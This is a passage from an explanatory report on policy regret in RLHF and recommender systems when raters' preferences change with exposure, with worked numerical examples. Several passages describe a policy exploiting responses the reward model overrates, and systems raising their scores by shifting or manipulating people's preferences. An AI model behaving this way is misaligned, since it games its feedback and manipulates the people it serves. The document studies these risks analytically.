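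A model can also distort its feedback without changing anyone's mind. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) studies a loop in which the policy exploits responses the reward model overrates, and retraining on them reinforces the errors. The policy changes the reward model's training data, but the raters' preferences stay fixed, so policy regret and ordinary regret are the same when measured by those preferences.

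### Raters who never forget

Arora and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee policy regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, if raters may respond to the whole history in any way. For example, raters might disapprove of everything from the second round on if the learner's first answer is the one it was most likely to give, and approve of everything otherwise. If the learner gives that first answer with probability p, it loses about pT on average, while using any other answer throughout would have lost nothing. With two possible answers, p is at least one half.

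The learner's ordinary regret is zero because from the second round on every answer gets the same score. The learner also can't correct its mistake, because it observes how raters react only after the damage is permanent.

The proof concerns a single history that the learner can't repeat. A developer with many raters could show one group only C and another only F, then compare approval after 100 rounds. With one final rating per person, about 90 raters in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between approval rates of 50% and 30% (calculated for this reference). This comparison works only if the groups don't influence each other, and it becomes expensive when there are many policies to test.

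### Raters who forget

The positive result requires *bounded memory*, meaning that approval depends only on the current answer and the previous m. Arora and colleagues take an ordinary bandit algorithm, make it repeat each choice for a block of τ rounds, and then give it the block's average score as if it were the score from one round. Answers from earlier blocks affect only the first m rounds of a block. After that, raters behave as if they had always seen the current answer.

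Suppose weary raters recover after 100 rounds of C. In blocks of 200 rounds, C averages 0.35 after a long spell of F, and F averages 0.45 after a long spell of C, so F still looks better. In blocks of 1,000 rounds, C averages 0.47 and F averages 0.33, so the learner can see that C is better (calculated for this reference).

If the original algorithm has regret of at most R(J) over J rounds, the block version has policy regret of at most

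$$\tau\,R\!\left(\frac{T}{\tau}\right)+\frac{Tm}{\tau}+\tau.$$

Longer blocks reduce the second term, the error from earlier answers, but leave fewer blocks to learn from. For EXP3, whose ordinary regret grows like √J, the best block length gives policy regret of order T^(2/3). Halving the average shortfall therefore takes eight times as many rounds, compared with four times as many if regret grew like √T.

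The constants in the bound are large. With two styles, a memory of 100 rounds and a run of a million rounds, the best block length is about 1,600 rounds and the bound is about 189,000, or 0.19 per round, which is nearly the full 0.2 difference between C at 0.5 and F at 0.3. The algorithm can also run without knowing m, but the prescribed blocks then exceed 100 rounds only in runs of more than 9.7 million rounds (calculated for this reference).

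Iterative DPO also keeps one policy for a large batch, but it produces few batches. Meta's Llama 2 campaign had 14. With J = 14, the EXP3 bound for two options is 11.7, or 0.83 per batch, when the largest possible loss is 1 (calculated for this reference). The block method also needs an approval score for each batch, which comparisons between the model's own answers don't provide.

*Bandits with Switching Costs* (Dekel, Ding and colleagues, 2013) proves that the T^(2/3) rate is optimal for bounded memory, up to logarithmic factors. The hard cases include one that needs a memory of only one round, in which the learner incurs an extra loss each time it changes its choice. For that problem, *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs* (2026) gives a rate of (T/log T)^(2/3).

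A better rate is possible if raters respond by a rule that never changes. Arora (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, proves policy regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, against an opponent whose behaviour depends smoothly on the learner's last m policies. The learner's model class must contain the true response rule, and the learner must be able to infer the game's hidden state from what it observes. An extension lets the influence of older policies fade gradually instead of ending after m policies. If raters also change for outside reasons, the rule changes and the theorem does not apply. In the theorem, the learner also receives numerical rewards instead of votes.

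### Bandits with adaptive preferences

Recommendation research has more specific models of how exposure changes people. In *Diversified Recommendations for Agents with Adaptive Preferences* (Agarwal and Brown, 2022), a recommender shows a menu of k out of n items in each round, and a person picks one with probability proportional to its preference score. The scores depend on what share of the person's past choices went to each item. The recommender then receives a reward for the chosen item, such as advertising revenue, and the rewards can vary arbitrarily between rounds. With k = 2, the choice resembles a vote between two responses.

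The theorem makes two main assumptions. Every item always keeps a minimum score, so the person sometimes picks it. The recommender must also be able to work out the scores for every possible history from behaviour in a small range of histories, as it can when the scores are low-degree polynomials.

Choosing a comparator is harder. Agarwal and Brown prove that no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than T against the best fixed random choice of menus, even if it knows how preferences respond. In their counterexample, an algorithm can match that comparator's later rewards only by making an early commitment it can't undo. They therefore compare the recommender only with mixes of chosen items that it could produce regardless of the person's history. If all scores are equal and menus have two items, no such mix can give one item more than half of the choices. Regret against this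 restricted comparator is of order T^(3/4).

The later paper *Online Recommendations for Agents with Discounted Adaptive Preferences* (Agarwal and Brown, 2023) studies agents whose memory of old choices fades. The last column of the table shows the bounds for a million rounds, calculated for this reference by leaving out constants, logarithmic factors and the dependence on the number of items.

| Length of memory | Main assumption about scores | Comparator | Bound | Example |
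|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history | They change smoothly with past choices | Mixes available from any history | T^(3/4) | 31,600 |
| About √T rounds | They change smoothly with past choices | Mixes available from any history | T^(7/8) | 178,000 |
| About √T rounds | They also rise roughly in line with familiarity | Nearly every mix | T^(3/4) | 31,600 |
| Fixed number of rounds | They rise roughly in line with familiarity, and rewards change rarely | Nearly every mix | T^(5/6) | 100,000 |

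If the person has a long memory, their preferences change slowly, so the recommender can estimate them more easily. But if the memory is too long, the recommender can't move those preferences toward higher rewards before the rewards change again. The stronger comparator in the last two rows is possible because frequently showing an item makes the person like it more. The recommender achieves low regret partly by changing the person's tastes, and the regret counts only the recommender's reward.

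*From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs* (Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo, 2025) studies comparisons directly. In its model, the pair of responses that the learner shows a user affects the user's next state, and the comparator moves through the states that its own choices produce. With K responses, N states, H steps per episode and T episodes, the best possible regret for Borda scores is of order (H³NK)^(1/3)·T^(2/3) in long runs. If pairs had no effect on the next state, the regret would be lower by a factor of H^(1/3), which is 2 for eight steps. The model could describe a conversation in which each answer affects the user's next request, but it doesn't cover a lasting change of mind, because the state resets after every episode and the sequence of preference tables is fixed in advance.

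All these results except the last compare the learner with fixed choices or fixed mixes, but alternating between options may do better than either. *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects* (2020) studies options that lose value with repetition and recover with rest, such as songs in a playlist. If all options are equally good and lose and recover value in the same known way, the best policy cycles through them. A learner with zero policy regret against every fixed option could therefore do worse than a policy that rotates styles.

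### Whose preferences set the benchmark?

Policy regret specifies which raters each policy faces, but not whether their scores are the right standard for judging it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, compare eight possible standards. One uses a person's initial preferences, another uses their preferences in each round, and a third uses their final preferences.

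Comparing the original example with one in which raters come to like F more shows how these standards differ. In the new example, raters approve of F 40% of the time for the first 100 rounds. After that, they approve of F 80% of the time and C 30%. Raters who see only C still approve of it 50% of the time. The table shows which style does better over 10,000 rounds and by how much. This lead, calculated for this reference, is the policy regret of always using the other style.

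| Preferences that count | Raters tire of F | F grows on raters |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | F, by 1,000 | C, by 1,000 |
| Current, in each round | C, by 1,970 | F, by 2,960 |
| Final, under each policy | C, by 2,000 | F, by 3,000 |

If a policy is judged by people's initial preferences, it gains nothing by making them easier to please, because their later scores don't count. But this approach also ignores people who have changed their minds for good reasons, and it can even make them unhappy. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man wants to become a poet but would hate being one. An assistant that serves his initial ambition would keep encouraging him after he had come to regret it.

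When the people who experience each answer judge it by their current preferences, a policy can raise its total score by changing those people. Carroll and colleagues prove, for a simple class of problems, that changing a person becomes optimal over a long enough period if the changed person gives higher scores on average. When raters come to like F over time, changing them gives a higher total score after 134 rounds (calculated for this reference).

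The **final preferences** standard judges outcomes by the preferences people end up with, since they may judge better with experience and hindsight. But it ignores their earlier preferences, so it can reward manipulation even more strongly. Carroll and colleagues see standard RLHF as similar to this standard, because raters judge a response after reading it and the response may have persuaded them. Over a whole campaign, though, each vote records the rater's preferences in that round, which is closer to the current-preference standard (this report's own observation).

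Another standard uses the preferences people would have had without the system. A second allows a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing under every set of preferences people could come to hold. Suppose doing nothing gives users C. If raters tire of F, it passes the second standard because fresh and weary raters both score it above C. If raters come to like F more, it fails because fresh raters prefer C (calculated for this reference).

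A style can pass this test while approval halves because the test never compares one group's scores with another's. The policy regret of 1,970 depends on that comparison. It reflects a real loss if weary raters are less satisfied, but if they have only become stricter graders, it partly reflects a change of scale. Approval rates alone can't distinguish the two cases.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how far a policy may shift someone's preferences while it pursues their estimated well-being. The limits would come from the person's *meta-preferences*, which are their preferences about how a system may influence what they want. A regret bound could then compare the learner only with policies that respect these limits, but the developer would still have to choose how to measure well-being.

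Hiring practices can partly make this choice by default. If a developer brings in new raters every week, they may not see enough of F to tire of it. Their votes then measure only initial preferences, and F continues to score 0.6 in training while long-term users give it 0.3. If the same raters stay for months, their votes include the effect of exposure, but they may tire of a style that occasional users would still enjoy (an argument made for this reference).
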